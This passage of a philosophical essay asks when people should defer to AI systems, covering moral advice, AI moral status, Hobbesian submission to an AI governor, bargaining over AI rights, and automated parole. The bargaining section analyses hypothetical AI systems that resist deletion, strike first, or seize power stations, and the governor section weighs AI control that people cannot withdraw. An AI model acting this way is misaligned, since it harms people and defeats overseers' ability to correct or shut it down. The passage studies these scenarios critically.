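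None of these numbers shows that the advice was right. People rate moral advice by their own moral sense, so a high rating means that the advice agreed with them or persuaded them. They might well give a low rating to advice based on something they had missed. The same problem affects a preprint by Danica Dillion and colleagues, reported by Scientific American, in which 900 online evaluators rated advice from GPT-4o, a later model, as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. Their ratings are some evidence that the advice was more correct, but they can't identify a system whose moral judgement is better than the evaluators' own, which is what the man with the promise needs.

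Writing style may also explain some of the ratings. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues this about an earlier study in which people compared GPT-4's moral reasoning with that of undergraduates. Meincke and colleagues reduced the problem by having GPT-4 imitate Appiah, but they couldn't fully separate the content of the advice from the quality of the writing. Their participants also weren't deferring, since none had to act on a reply.

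Moral advice can influence people who find its reasons unconvincing or are given none. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) tested this with the question of whether to sacrifice one person to save five, and the advice influenced what people thought was right even when it came without an argument.

It is also unclear whether these systems have a stable moral judgement to defer to. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on the same two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. If those dilemmas have right answers, at least one version gave some bad advice. MedEthEx, a much older system, learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on cases such as a patient's refusal of treatment. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that it couldn't learn from two trainers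 who disagreed. A doctor who followed it would at best have been following an approximation of one ethicist's judgement.

Researchers could count a system's errors on moral questions that nearly everyone answers the same way, and a system that did badly would be unfit to follow. But the man could learn little about his promise from a good score, because the promise is as open to dispute as the council's choice between a flood wall and a clinic.

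### A moral status above that of persons

Some philosophers think that a being with much greater capacities than ours could matter more than we do. The debate began with human enhancement. In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), Allen Buchanan argued that personhood is a threshold. Anyone with the relevant capacities has the full status of a person, and greater capacities don't raise that status, just as a brilliant person doesn't matter more than an ordinary one.

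Thomas Douglas replied in *Human Enhancement and Supra-Personal Moral Status* (2013) that Buchanan had not ruled out a moral status higher than that of persons. If greater mental capacities help explain why persons have a higher status than mice, it is hard to be sure that persons have the highest status possible. If beings with a higher status came to exist, ordinary people might lose some of their protection against being harmed for the sake of others.

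*Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) applies the worry to AI, noting that artificial agents with superhuman status could acquire a legitimate claim to most of the world's scarce resources, even at humanity's expense. Schwitzgebel and Garza consider the related idea that a system capable of superhuman joy and suffering would deserve more consideration than a person. They don't rule it out, but observe that emotionally volatile people don't seem to deserve more consideration than calm ones.

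Suppose Douglas is right and such a system exists. In a power cut, a hospital might then have to power the system before a patient's ventilator, which would be horrifying. But even if the system's interests came first, it wouldn't follow that the system should decide who gets the electricity. Its large stake in the answer would be a good reason to let someone else decide.

Most people think that humans have a higher moral status than dogs. If higher status were enough to justify deference, your dog would have reason to follow any passer-by. It has better reason to follow you, because you know about traffic and care what happens to it. A being with a much higher status than ours might also know much more than we do, and that could be an excellent reason to follow it. But the reason would then be its knowledge, and people would need evidence of that knowledge whatever the being's status.

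### Whether present AI systems have moral standing

Even if moral standing gives people little reason to follow AI systems, it would affect how people may treat those systems. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar report that both sides of the main debate about present systems assume that this depends on sentience.

Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argue that people have a duty to give moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious, and that some AI systems will meet this standard by 2030. Jonathan Birch also recommends precautions in proportion to the risk, even while experts disagree. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started a research programme on model welfare in 2025. People can support all of this without believing that any present system is sentient, as long as they think it possible and think that causing suffering on an industrial scale would be bad enough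 to justify some care.

Sceptics think this possibility is remote, or that the precautions have dangers of their own. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in 2025 that computation alone can't produce conscious experience, because consciousness depends on the causal powers of biological mechanisms. He is more worried that people will be misled into believing machines have moral standing. Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks consciousness arises from structural features of brains that neural networks can't easily reproduce on currently practicable hardware. Joanna Bryson has long opposed rights for robots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* describes a trend towards the view that nothing can have moral standing without sentience. If the sceptics are right, excessive caution could do great harm. In an example from Schwitzgebel and Garza, rescuers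 might let five people die in a fire to save six robots that turn out to have no experiences.

A system's own statements don't settle the dispute. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) mentions a proposal by Perez and Long to use such self-reports to assess moral status. But language models learn from human writing, which is full of people describing their feelings, so a model might well produce the same descriptions whether or not it had feelings. Schwitzgebel now thinks that nobody, including experts, knows whether AI systems are conscious. He recommends building only systems that are clearly conscious or clearly not.

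Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reject the assumption that standing depends on sentience, but they agree with the sceptics that present systems aren't persons. They doubt that a language model has the two moral powers, even with added software for memory and planning, and expect that engineers would have to build those powers in deliberately.

According to philosophers such as David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh, who hold the relational view, moral standing arises from how people and things relate to each other rather than from any qualifying property. Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) take up this view in *Alignment Is Not Enough* because nobody can verify what, if anything, goes on inside an AI system. They don't claim that present systems are conscious. They cite an experiment in which 1,163 people gave more moral consideration to AI systems with features such as a physical body, emotional expression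 and helpful behaviour. They also discuss how some users of Replika, a companion app, had worse mental health after its maker changed its characters' personalities.

The Replika case is good evidence that companies owe something to people who become attached to their products, but much weaker evidence that anyone owes something to Replika. Companies can add most of the features that impressed the people in the experiment, so on a simple relational view a company could give its product moral standing by making it more charming and remove that standing in the next update. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry raises the question of how far this kind of anti-realism can go. A relational theorist could answer that only deep or lasting relationships count, but then she has to say which relationships those are without appealing to what the system is like.

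The relational view has a further difficulty with deference. If a town followed an AI system's decisions for thirty years, the relationship might by then have given the system some standing. But that standing couldn't have been the town's reason for following the system in the first year.

### Whether deference requires standing

People can have good reason to defer to something without moral standing. Pilots have excellent reason to follow TCAS, and the man with the promise could have good reason to follow a notebook, though neither TCAS nor a notebook can be wronged. These cases also answer the objection that the chess engine example shows only that deference is sensible when nothing important is at stake.

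Moral standing also isn't generally enough to require deference. An infant has moral standing but makes no decisions for anyone to follow, and you can ignore many of the decisions your neighbour makes even though he has moral standing too. Having a higher moral status than a person wouldn't change this.

When a decision properly belongs to the one making it, moral standing and the ability to choose can be enough reason for others to defer. A patient doesn't have to prove that he is a good judge of operations before his doctor accepts his refusal. If an AI system became a person, people would have to accept some of its decisions about itself for the same reason, including some they thought foolish. They would still need evidence that it was reliable before letting it decide which road to take in a flood. They might also have less freedom to use it, because a person can decline to guide drivers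 home even if they are good at it.

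## Security through submission or bargain

The driver can delete her app and the council can overrule its traffic system, but some writers expect AI systems that nobody could overrule, powerful enough to protect or threaten a whole society. People might then seek safety by submitting to such a system or bargaining with it.

### Hobbes on protection and obedience

The classic argument for submission comes from Thomas Hobbes. He thought that people without a government live in fear, because anyone may attack first in case the others do. They escape by promising to obey a power strong enough to keep them safe. Hobbes argues in chapter 21 of *Leviathan* that subjects owe a sovereign obedience only as long as he can protect them, since safety is the purpose of their promise. "The end of obedience is protection," he writes, and people naturally obey whoever provides it.

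Hobbes describes two ways a government can begin. In one, people who fear each other agree on a ruler. In the other, the subject of chapter 20 of *Leviathan*, a conqueror threatens people and they promise to obey in return for their lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* explains that he thought the two equally legitimate, because people act from fear in both and because a government's legitimacy depends on whether it protects them rather than on how it came to power. He also denied that fear makes a choice unfree. In his example, a man who throws his goods into the sea because he is afraid the ship will sink does so willingly, since he could have refused.

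If Hobbes is right, people could owe obedience even to an AI system that had seized power, provided they had promised to obey it and it kept them safe. On his account, the ruler needn't be wise, good, or capable of being wronged, but it must be able to accept a promise. Hobbes thought nobody could make a covenant with an animal, because animals don't understand speech.

The argument applies to few AI systems, because only one that could enforce its own decisions would be a candidate for Hobbes's sovereign. *AI and the Social Contract* (Chung and Schiff, 2025) tests the use of AI in government against five theories of the social contract, including Hobbes's. It treats AI systems as channels through which people exercise political power, not as agents. That seems right for software that decides who gets a welfare payment, since it can't protect anyone by itself.

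A defender of the respect-based account might cite chapter 10, *Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour, and Worthiness*, where Hobbes holds that to obey someone is to honour him. But honour in his sense is much closer to a climber's respect for the weather than to the respect people owe one another. A man's power is his present means of getting some future good. His worth is what others would give to use that power, and they honour him by rating his worth highly. Nobody obeys a man who they think can neither help nor hurt them, so their obedience shows a high estimate of his power, whether or not he uses it justly.

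### An AI nanny and a superintelligent governor

In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked whether humanity should build a global "AI nanny" to delay the arrival of much more powerful AI until people understood it better. The nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people. It would control a large force of robots and have access to worldwide surveillance, and it would stop anyone developing technologies that threatened its work. It would also help to end disease and scarcity. Goertzel would give it a strong inhibition against doing anything that most people would oppose if they knew about it in advance, and would require it to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

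The philosopher Phil Torres (now Émile P. Torres) started closer to Hobbes in *Superintelligence and the Future of Governance* (2018). New technologies, such as virus engineering, may soon let a few people kill millions. Governments could respond by watching everyone, but Torres argued that the same technologies were weakening their ability to enforce the law. A state that can't protect its citizens is failing to uphold the social contract. The only plausible solution Torres saw was a single world order run by a friendly superintelligence, a system far more intelligent than people whose goals include human flourishing.

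These proposals apply the instrumental account on the largest scale. Torres gives a good reason to want better protection, but a much weaker reason to expect a superintelligent governor to provide it. Suppose the risk of catastrophe without a governor is 0.1 per cent a year, or about 10 per cent over a century. If a governor would remove that risk but had a 10 per cent chance of causing an equally bad catastrophe, people would gain almost nothing by installing it. If the annual risk were 1 per cent, the risk over a century would be about 63 per cent, and people might reasonably accept a much riskier governor.

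Nobody knows the annual risk or the risk from the governor. People could reduce the annual risk over time, for example by developing vaccines faster, but they would take on most of the risk from the governor on the day they gave it control. They also couldn't first estimate that risk by observing many similar cases.

### A subject who cannot withdraw

Hobbes thought that a conqueror's prisoner has a duty to obey only if he has made a covenant to do so. If the conqueror spares his life and leaves him at liberty on condition that he obeys, the prisoner can accept and become a subject. A man in chains, who is "not trusted with the liberty of his body", has made no such covenant and may escape however he can.

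People living under Goertzel's nanny could walk about freely, so by this test they would be subjects rather than captives. Hobbes gave subjects no general right to change their ruler, but they regain their freedom when the ruler can no longer protect them. Under a human ruler, they may be able to use that freedom. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, Hobbes assumed that people are similar enough in strength and intelligence that nobody is invulnerable. A tyrant has to sleep, and he needs soldiers and taxpayers, who may desert him if he leaves them in danger. A system with its own robots and power stations would need neither soldiers nor taxpayers. If it stopped protecting people, they would no longer have a duty to obey it, but they might have no way to escape its rule.

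Hobbes's critics have long asked who is to judge whether a sovereign protects people well enough. If every subject judges for himself, it seems that people never left the state of nature, and Hobbes's contemporary Bishop Bramhall called *Leviathan* a "Rebell's Catechism". Under an AI governor, the danger would be that nobody could judge. If the AI ran the surveillance and reported that it had prevented forty attacks last year, nobody else could tell whether there had been forty attacks or none.

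If anyone can switch off an AI governor, it can't protect people from whoever most wants to switch it off. Hobbes makes a similar point about human rulers in chapter 21 of *Leviathan*, where he says that a sovereign's grant of liberty is void if it leaves him unable to keep his subjects safe.

This is a good objection to a single switch, but people could withdraw in other ways. Shutting the system down could require a large majority of countries to agree, and to confirm their decision some months later. Terrorists couldn't easily meet that condition, but it wouldn't stop countries that had lost confidence in the system. Goertzel's safeguards are weaker. The nanny would judge for itself what most people would oppose, and after 200 years control would go to another AI rather than back to people.

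If people had no way to withdraw, it might still be sensible for them to comply, as it is for Hart's victim to hand over his money. But having a reason to obey an AI that already has power over them wouldn't give them a reason to put themselves in that position.

### Why each side might attack first

Bargaining would leave people with more control than submission would, if they could find terms that both sides would keep. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein work out such a bargain for AI systems that can plan strategically and whose goals partly conflict with people's. These systems have "moderate power", meaning that people can't reliably control them, but the systems can't be sure of defeating people with little loss to themselves.

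Under present law, such a system would be its owner's property. If it shared 40 per cent of its owner's goals, the owner would do better to delete it and use one that shared 80 per cent. The first system couldn't pursue its goals once deleted, so it would have reason to resist. The police and perhaps the army would then side with the owner, giving the system reason to act against them too. A limited attack would invite retaliation, so each side would do best to make its first attack decisive.

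Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side can attack the other or ignore it.

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI ignores people** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by ignoring them. So the AI does better by attacking, whatever people do, and the same reasoning applies to people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if they ignored each other. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

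The model depends only on the order of the payoffs, and that order is an assumption. Salib and Goldstein say that other payoffs would produce other games, and that they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. They also treat all people as one player and all AI systems as another, although a rival company might shelter the AI, or another AI might warn people about it. The model therefore shows how two sides that would both prefer peace could end up in conflict, but not that this is likely.

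Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help, because it already expects people to destroy it. Giving it a right not to be deleted may not help much either. Suppose people respect this right but make the AI work almost entirely for them, so that its payoff is 1,500 and theirs is 3,500. The AI will obey, because it would get only 1,000 by fighting, and people will keep exploiting it, because they would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone.

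This peace is fragile. If attacking an opponent who doesn't fight back were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people and the AI would have only 3,999 to divide. The AI would need more than 1,000 to obey and people would need more than 3,000 to keep to the arrangement, so no division would satisfy both. Any such right also requires people to give something up, so the AI has reason to doubt that they will keep respecting the right, especially if they see the AI growing stronger.

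### How contracts change the game

A trade, by contrast, leaves both sides better off. People might give an AI some computing time to use as it likes, and in return it might design a vaccine. At present neither side could count on such a deal, because a court wouldn't enforce the AI's promise and the AI's owner could confiscate whatever it earned.

Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property, and sue people who damage them or their property, all of which corporations already have. Without property, an AI would gain nothing from its contracts. And if people could destroy it with impunity, any deal they offered it would be more like a threat.

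The two sides couldn't just sign a contract not to attack each other, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But a court can enforce a series of small contracts, such as one for each new vaccine. In the model, each side gains 3 from every completed trade and at most 5,000 from an attack, which ends the trading. If both sides expect to make at least 1,667 trades, worth 5,001 to each, they can do better by trading than by attacking.

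Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, which means counting later gains for less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just raise the number of trades needed. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each trade counts for a fraction *d* less than the one before, all future trades together are worth at most 3/*d*, which is more than 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.06 per cent. With one trade a day, that is about 20 per cent a year. So if either side thought there was a 25 per cent chance each year that something else would end trade, no number of trades would make up for not attacking.

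In the model, an attacker also gets the same total whenever it attacks. In practice, it would probably keep much of what it had already earned, so it would compare the gains from attacking with those from future trades. A long history of profitable trade would not in itself prevent an attack. Salib and Goldstein accept that cooperation depends on having no fixed last trade. If both sides knew that trade would become worthless in a certain year, each would have reason to attack before then.

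Even when trade is worth more than attack, Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the new game is a "stag hunt", in which each side does best to cooperate if it expects the other to cooperate, and to attack if it expects an attack. The more trade is worth, the less confident each side needs to be that the other will trade. If trade would bring a side 5,001 altogether, it has to be about 99.9 per cent sure. If trade would bring 6,000, it only has to think the other side is more likely than not to trade, and if trade would bring 14,000, a 10 per cent chance is enough.

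That is why they suggest granting these rights early, before AI systems are dangerous. People would be giving up profits they could easily have taken, which would be better evidence of their intentions than a promise made under pressure.

Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade makes people less violent. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, giving Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares made them more likely to vote for peace. This is encouraging, but the people on both sides had roughly similar abilities and would continue to, whereas an AI system's abilities might change greatly between one contract and the next.

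### Where the bargain runs out

People also need something to sell. They might still have it even if AI systems could do every job better, by a principle economists have known since David Ricardo. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of legal work, so she pays an accountant $300 to do it more slowly. Likewise, an AI whose goal was to discover as many prime numbers as possible might pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the work better itself, so that it could spend its computing time on primes.

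Whether an AI would keep people working depends on what it is short of. An AI short of advanced computer chips could do so, because people don't need chips to live. But if it was short of energy, which people do need, it would do better to seize the world's power stations to run its own servers and, as Salib and Goldstein put it, "let humans starve in the dark."

Their example of dividing resources shows how the terms of a bargain depend on power. Suppose a war would destroy 20 per cent of everything and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so any deal that gives both more than 40 per cent is better for both. Now suppose that the AI would win 95 times in 100 and that the war would destroy only 2 per cent. The AI can expect about 93 per cent from fighting and people about 5 per cent. A deal could still benefit both, but people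 would get at most 7 per cent.

Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI might use the money it earned to become this powerful. They would let it keep its rights only if it did not buy weapons or political influence, or improve itself without human oversight. They would also deny it the right to copy itself freely or keep its activities private. If an AI is already so powerful that it would lose nothing by fighting people and gain nothing by trading with them, they think its rights will make no difference, because people will have lost either way.

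They add that if AI systems did something very frightening, people could revoke these rights with fewer moral qualms than they would have about revoking human rights, since they had granted the AI rights for the sake of safety. People would therefore keep some power to withdraw the rights, which the nanny's subjects would lack. But the AI systems would also know that their rights could be revoked. If people took rights only from systems that had attacked them, the others would have an extra reason not to attack. If people were likely to panic and punish every system for what one had done, a peaceful AI might attack first.

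### Leaving an AI alone is not obeying it

Even if Salib and Goldstein's argument succeeds, it gives people a reason to let an AI decide what to do with its own computing time, as they already let a neighbour decide what colour to paint her house, but no reason to let AI systems decide things for them. People would also have to pay what they owed, but someone who pays an AI for a vaccine can keep her agreement without accepting the AI's judgement about whether she should be vaccinated.

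Some contracts require deference. If an AI hired a technician to look after its servers, it might tell her to repair one rack before another, and she would do so even if she would have chosen a different order. She would have a duty to follow the instruction because she had agreed to, much as Hobbes thought that counsel becomes a command if someone covenants to follow it. Her duty would cover only the job, and she could resign.

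The diagnostic system had no complaint against the doctor who ignored it. But if an AI could make contracts and sue, it would have a complaint, at least in law, against a technician who took its money and did nothing. That doesn't settle whether she wronged the AI. Companies can sue too, yet many people would say that someone who cheats a company wrongs its shareholders but not the company itself.

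### Whether a bargain can create moral standing

Salib and Goldstein say their argument does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious or have any moral status, since only the systems' behaviour matters. The bargain therefore seems to rest on security alone, without assuming that AI has moral standing, though some philosophers think that moral claims themselves come from bargains of this kind.

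David Gauthier defends the best-known version in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argues that morality consists of the limits on their own conduct that self-interested people would rationally accept, because each does better if everyone accepts them. A "straightforward maximiser" breaks an agreement whenever she would gain by doing so. A "constrained maximiser" keeps fair agreements with others who will do the same, even when she could gain by cheating. Gauthier thinks people can tell fairly well which sort they are dealing with, so constrained maximisers get offers of cooperation that others miss, and do better overall.

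If Gauthier is right, a successful bargain with an AI might give it moral standing, even though the bargain was not meant to depend on that. People would begin by trading with the AI for their own safety. In time, both sides would accept limits on how they treated each other, and anyone who cheated the AI would wrong it, even if it had no experiences.

But Salib and Goldstein's players are straightforward maximisers, so successful trade isn't enough to give the AI standing. Suppose a storm knocks out an AI's defences for an hour, and people could seize all its computers at no risk. In the model, they should seize them if the computers are worth more than the trade they would lose. Constrained maximisers would leave the computers alone, and only they would be treating the AI as something with a claim on them. So the bargain would create standing only if the parties became willing to keep their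 word when doing so was against their interests.

Gauthier also differs from Hobbes about agreements made from fear. In his story, masters free their slaves in return for a promise to go on serving, expecting to save the cost of guards and whips. Once free, the former slaves stop serving. Gauthier thinks this is rational because they agreed only in order to escape coercion. An AI that traded with its owner only because he could otherwise delete it would be in much the same position, with no reason to keep the agreement once he lost that power. People who bargained with an AI purely from fear would likewise have no reason to keep their agreement if the fear went away.

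Even if a bargain did create standing, this would do little to support the respect-based account because, as on the relational view, the standing would come too late to be people's reason for bargaining. But questions of standing would then eventually arise for the instrumental account. A town that began trading with an AI just to stay safe might later owe it honest dealing for the AI's own sake.

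The main objection is that standing of this kind depends on power, because people have reason to bargain only with those who can help or hurt them. Gauthier accepted that animals, and people born with very severe disabilities, fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. On his view, an AI that felt nothing could have moral claims if it controlled the power grid, but an AI that suffered terribly would have none if it could do nothing for anyone. Most people will find this very hard to believe, and will find it even harder to believe that a severely disabled child has no moral claims.

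Contractarians can answer that parents care about their children and would insist on protecting them in any agreement. But then whoever hurts a child breaks an agreement with its parents, and an orphan might have no protection. Contractarians can also say that anyone may become ill or disabled, so self-interested people would agree to look after those who do. This covers a worker who loses her sight at fifty, but not someone who the others knew from the start could never contribute.

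John Rawls imagined people choosing principles without knowing how strong or talented they will be, so that nobody can use an advantage to get better terms. This protects weak people much better than an actual bargain does. But someone must first decide whose interests the imagined parties represent, and bargaining between people and AI systems can't settle this.

People have their own reason to hope that Gauthier is wrong. On his theory, if AI systems became strong enough to need nothing from people, people would be the ones with no moral claims, and the systems would not wrong them by taking the power stations.

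## What is owed to the people decided about

A driver who follows her navigation app takes most of the risk herself, but a parole officer who follows an AI system does not. If she keeps a man in prison because of the system's verdict, the public may be safer and nobody will blame her for any crime he might have committed if released, but he spends two more years in a cell.

The instrumental argument offers the prisoner very little, because its premises are about the officer who defers to the system. He could accept all of them and still ask why the officer's good reasons for following the system should settle what happens to him. Raz's test for authority doesn't help either, since a man who would never have hurt anyone does not act on his own reasons any better by staying in prison.

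Other people's safety can still help justify the decision to him. Someone who may have caught a dangerous infection can accept a week of quarantine for her neighbours' sake. But she can reasonably ask how much it protects them, who decided that she should bear the burden, and how she can object if the test was wrong.

Suppose 1,000 prisoners apply for parole, and 200 of them would commit a serious crime if released. The board can run its system on a lenient setting or a strict one, with these results:

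| | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| **Kept in prison, would have committed a serious crime** | 140 | 180 |
| **Kept in prison, would not have** | 160 | 320 |
| **Released, commit a serious crime** | 60 | 20 |
| **Released, do not** | 640 | 480 |

The strict setting prevents serious crimes by 40 more people, but it keeps another 160 harmless people in prison. It also makes more errors overall, 340 instead of 220. A board that cared only about the public's security would choose it anyway. Nobody could honestly tell one of those 160 people that the system was right about him, only that the board accepted such errors to make other people safer.

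### A decision without a master

A prisoner might still prefer to have the machine decide instead of the officer. Sparks and Jayaram argue in *Rule by Automation* (2022) that automated decisions can make people freer and more equal. They use "rule by automation" to mean any automated process that replaces officials' discretion in applying the law, from red-light cameras to parole algorithms.

The argument starts from neo-republicanism, a theory of freedom associated with Philip Pettit. Its standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes with her. She is still unfree, because he could interfere whenever he liked. Pettit calls this domination. It requires an agent with uncontrolled power to interfere intentionally in someone's choices, so a landslide that ruins a person's plans doesn't dominate her.

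The usual remedy is the rule of law, but officials still have to decide whether a prisoner is "ready for release" or whether a police officer had "reasonable suspicion" for a search. Pettit accepts such discretion if people can contest the decisions, have good grounds to trust the official and share control of the laws equally, and if the laws rest on reasons everyone can accept. In Pettit's view, someone who loses under those conditions has just had "tough luck". Sparks and Jayaram aren't satisfied, because they suspect that anyone searched by the police without consenting will feel subject to the officer's will, however much people trust the police.

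Some argue that people cannot be subject to an automated system's will, because it has none. If domination requires an agent with a will, replacing an official's discretion with a machine ends one form of domination without creating another. Pettit's test of freedom is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference, by which he means bowing and scraping. A prisoner who feels he has to laugh at a parole officer's jokes would have no reason to flatter a machine.

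Sparks and Jayaram make a similar case about equality. The philosopher Niko Kolodny writes favourably of inherited laws because living people have no continuing relations with the dead and so can't be their social inferiors. Sparks and Jayaram think people can't be the social inferiors of machines either. A badly designed system may interpret a rule unreasonably, but not in bad faith, because it has no ends of its own.

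Sparks and Jayaram reverse the respect-based account. They hold that people can accept a system's decisions more easily because there is nobody in it to respect or fear. If a system developed the rational agency that might earn it respect, it would lose this advantage, because it could then be a master. Developing the capacity to suffer would not remove the advantage, since a creature can suffer without having power over anyone.

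Sparks and Jayaram acknowledge in a footnote that their argument would not cover a highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will, but they consider such an AI a remote prospect. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, uses a looser standard. He thinks a system very likely has power over people if it can substantially affect them, could do otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. It needn't be conscious or a moral agent, and he regards chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude as fairly clear cases. If Lazar is right, Sparks and Jayaram's argument covers fewer machines. It still covers a fixed formula that adds up points for good conduct, but it may not cover an AI agent that interviews prisoners and chooses which records to request.

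### Whose will the system carries out

People write even fixed formulas, so officials who can design the system however they like may keep all their old power and use it earlier, when they design the system.

Sparks and Jayaram reply that this would already be some improvement. They quote the political theorist Frank Lovett, who argues that public rules reduce domination even when a powerful group writes them, because people know where they stand and needn't curry favour. But neo-republicans want more than predictable treatment by the powerful, so Sparks and Jayaram describe the conditions under which a system would not carry out its makers' will:

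- *Public control.* The people's representatives, or those to whom they delegate the task, put the system in place.
- *Contestability.* Citizens can challenge its decisions before a person or another automated system.
- *Acceptable reasons.* It gives weight only to factors that everyone can accept.

They imagine a bank whose loan algorithm fails on every count, and conclude that it merely encodes the bankers' interests.

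Allowing appeals to a person brings back human discretion. Sparks and Jayaram accept this, but point out that the first decision has consequences even if someone later reverses it. That seems right, since a man who wins his appeal after four months has still spent four months in prison. His grievance is much worse if he was there because an official disliked him.

Predictability is harder to secure. A prisoner can plan around a published scheme that gives him points for finishing a course. But a system trained on thousands of old cases might treat identical files identically and still leave him with no idea how to earn his release. Sparks and Jayaram say that people could better anticipate such a system's decisions if it were sufficiently transparent, which is hard to achieve with a large neural network.

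A different objection is that domination may not need a dominator. In *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, Gädeke (2020) argues that a man who points a gun at someone walking through a park does not dominate his victim, though many neo-republicans, including Pettit, are inclined to say he does. As Sparks and Jayaram recount her argument, a mugger in a sexist society could overpower a man as well as a woman, but he would face effective punishment for attacking the man. The men in the park are therefore not dominated, while the women are at a disadvantage whether or not a mugger ever turns up.

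If Gädeke is right, removing the official may leave domination in place. For example, a country's parole rules might count arrests while its police patrol one district much more heavily than the others. Men from that district would stay in prison longer even if no officer wished them ill, and software that applied the same rules would keep them there just as long.

*Bearing the Moral Weight* (Susienka, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, an American program that predicts whether people will reoffend. It wrongly rated black people as high risk more often than white people, and wrongly rated white people as low risk more often than black people. Its owner, Equivant, rejects many of the criticisms.

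Sparks and Jayaram reply that if domination is about unequal status, automation still helps, because designers can restrict a system to acceptable factors more reliably than they can restrict a person. Their argument applies only to well-designed systems. A badly designed one could repeat the same injustice in every prison in the country, which no single officer could do. But researchers can find the pattern by comparing the system's scores with what people later did, and they would struggle to do that with officers who don't record scores.

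### Someone to blame

Sparks and Jayaram think their argument leaves some grounds for concern. They suspect that anyone who imagines a machine sending them to prison will feel deeply uneasy, even if the sentence is perfectly just. They look for an explanation in the republican idea that citizens should rule and be ruled in turn.

A machine that decides on parole can never be subject to such a decision itself, because it can't go to prison. Few parole officers go to prison either, but the legal scholars Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that it matters whether the officer and the prisoner could have had each other's roles. If they could, the officer can see the decision as a constraint the whole community has placed on itself. Sparks and Jayaram doubt that this is enough. They imagine a society that chooses its rulers at random in childhood and lets them rule for life. Anyone might have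 become a ruler, but nobody would see the rulers' decisions as democratic.

Sparks and Jayaram put more weight on blame. When an officer judges a prisoner, the prisoner can judge her too, and she can feel his resentment. He can criticise a machine, but he can't sensibly resent it, and its designers may say that they never foresaw a case like his. They compare this to a marriage in which both partners have an equal say and can contest decisions, but neither is open to the other's anger or reproach. Such a marriage seems to lack something essential, but Sparks and Jayaram aren't sure how much this matters, since society "isn't like a marriage".

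Having no individual officer to blame for a parole decision may matter less than some people fear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination notes that people typically have cause to resent the institutions that dominate them, not only individuals, so a prisoner can resent the parole board. Also, the more an officer cares about blame, the more reason she has to refuse parole, because she may be named in the newspapers if a man she releases kills someone, but nobody will ever learn that a man she kept in prison was harmless.

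### Bearing the weight of a decision

Susienka thinks handing such decisions to a machine wrongs people, even if the machine always reaches the same conclusions as human experts. Her argument is about people whose roles already give them duties to each other, such as those of judges to defendants, doctors to patients and citizens to fellow citizens.

Susienka argues that these duties include recognition respect, which requires a person to "bear the moral weight" of a decision that could change someone's life. Someone has to endorse the judgement for this particular man, knowing what it will mean for his life, and take responsibility for it even if it is correct. An officer who merely passes on an AI system's verdict doesn't do this, and so treats a grave decision as routine paperwork. She thinks the AI system can't do it either, because it has no self-consciousness and doesn't share human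 vulnerability.

Susienka's argument is about respect owed to the prisoner, so it doesn't support deferring to AI systems that deserve respect. She adds that even if a system could bear the moral weight of a decision, people would still have to ask whether they should hand that responsibility to something that doesn't share their obligations to one another.

Susienka also thinks people harm themselves by handing over these decisions. A judge who must apply a harsh law to one person after another is likely to keep asking whether the law is right. She draws on John Dewey, who thought that democracies break down when citizens lose their sense of "effective responsibility" for their society. After ten years of accepting a system's refusals, a parole board might have nobody left who would notice that the rules were cruel.

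She is less convincing when she objects that a statistical verdict is about people like the prisoner rather than about him, and claims that probability reveals nothing about an individual case. An officer who hesitates because other men with the prisoner's history have reoffended is also generalising, and probably less carefully. The prisoner can fairly demand that whoever decides consider what sets him apart, such as a recent stroke that has left him barely able to walk. Either a machine or a tired officer with forty files to read may miss such a detail.

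Susienka doubts that requiring a human signature would solve the problem, since people whose job is to check a machine seldom have much incentive to override it. She quotes a Council of Europe report in which the legal scholar Karen Yeung warns that such people can become "moral crumple zones", there mainly to take the blame when something goes wrong.

Her standard still leaves room for some deference. An officer could rely on the system to estimate how likely a man is to reoffend, then decide for herself whether that risk justifies two more years in prison. She could tell him her decision in person and answer for it. But Susienka would object if the officer deferred on the whole question because she believed the AI knew best.

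### The same refusal from an officer and from a machine

Two men with identical records apply for parole in neighbouring regions. In one, an officer reads the man's file, talks to him for forty minutes and refuses. In the other, a system that meets all of Sparks and Jayaram's conditions processes an identical file and refuses. Both men receive the same written reasons, have the same right of appeal and can apply again in two years. Both refusals are correct, because each man would have committed a serious assault if released.

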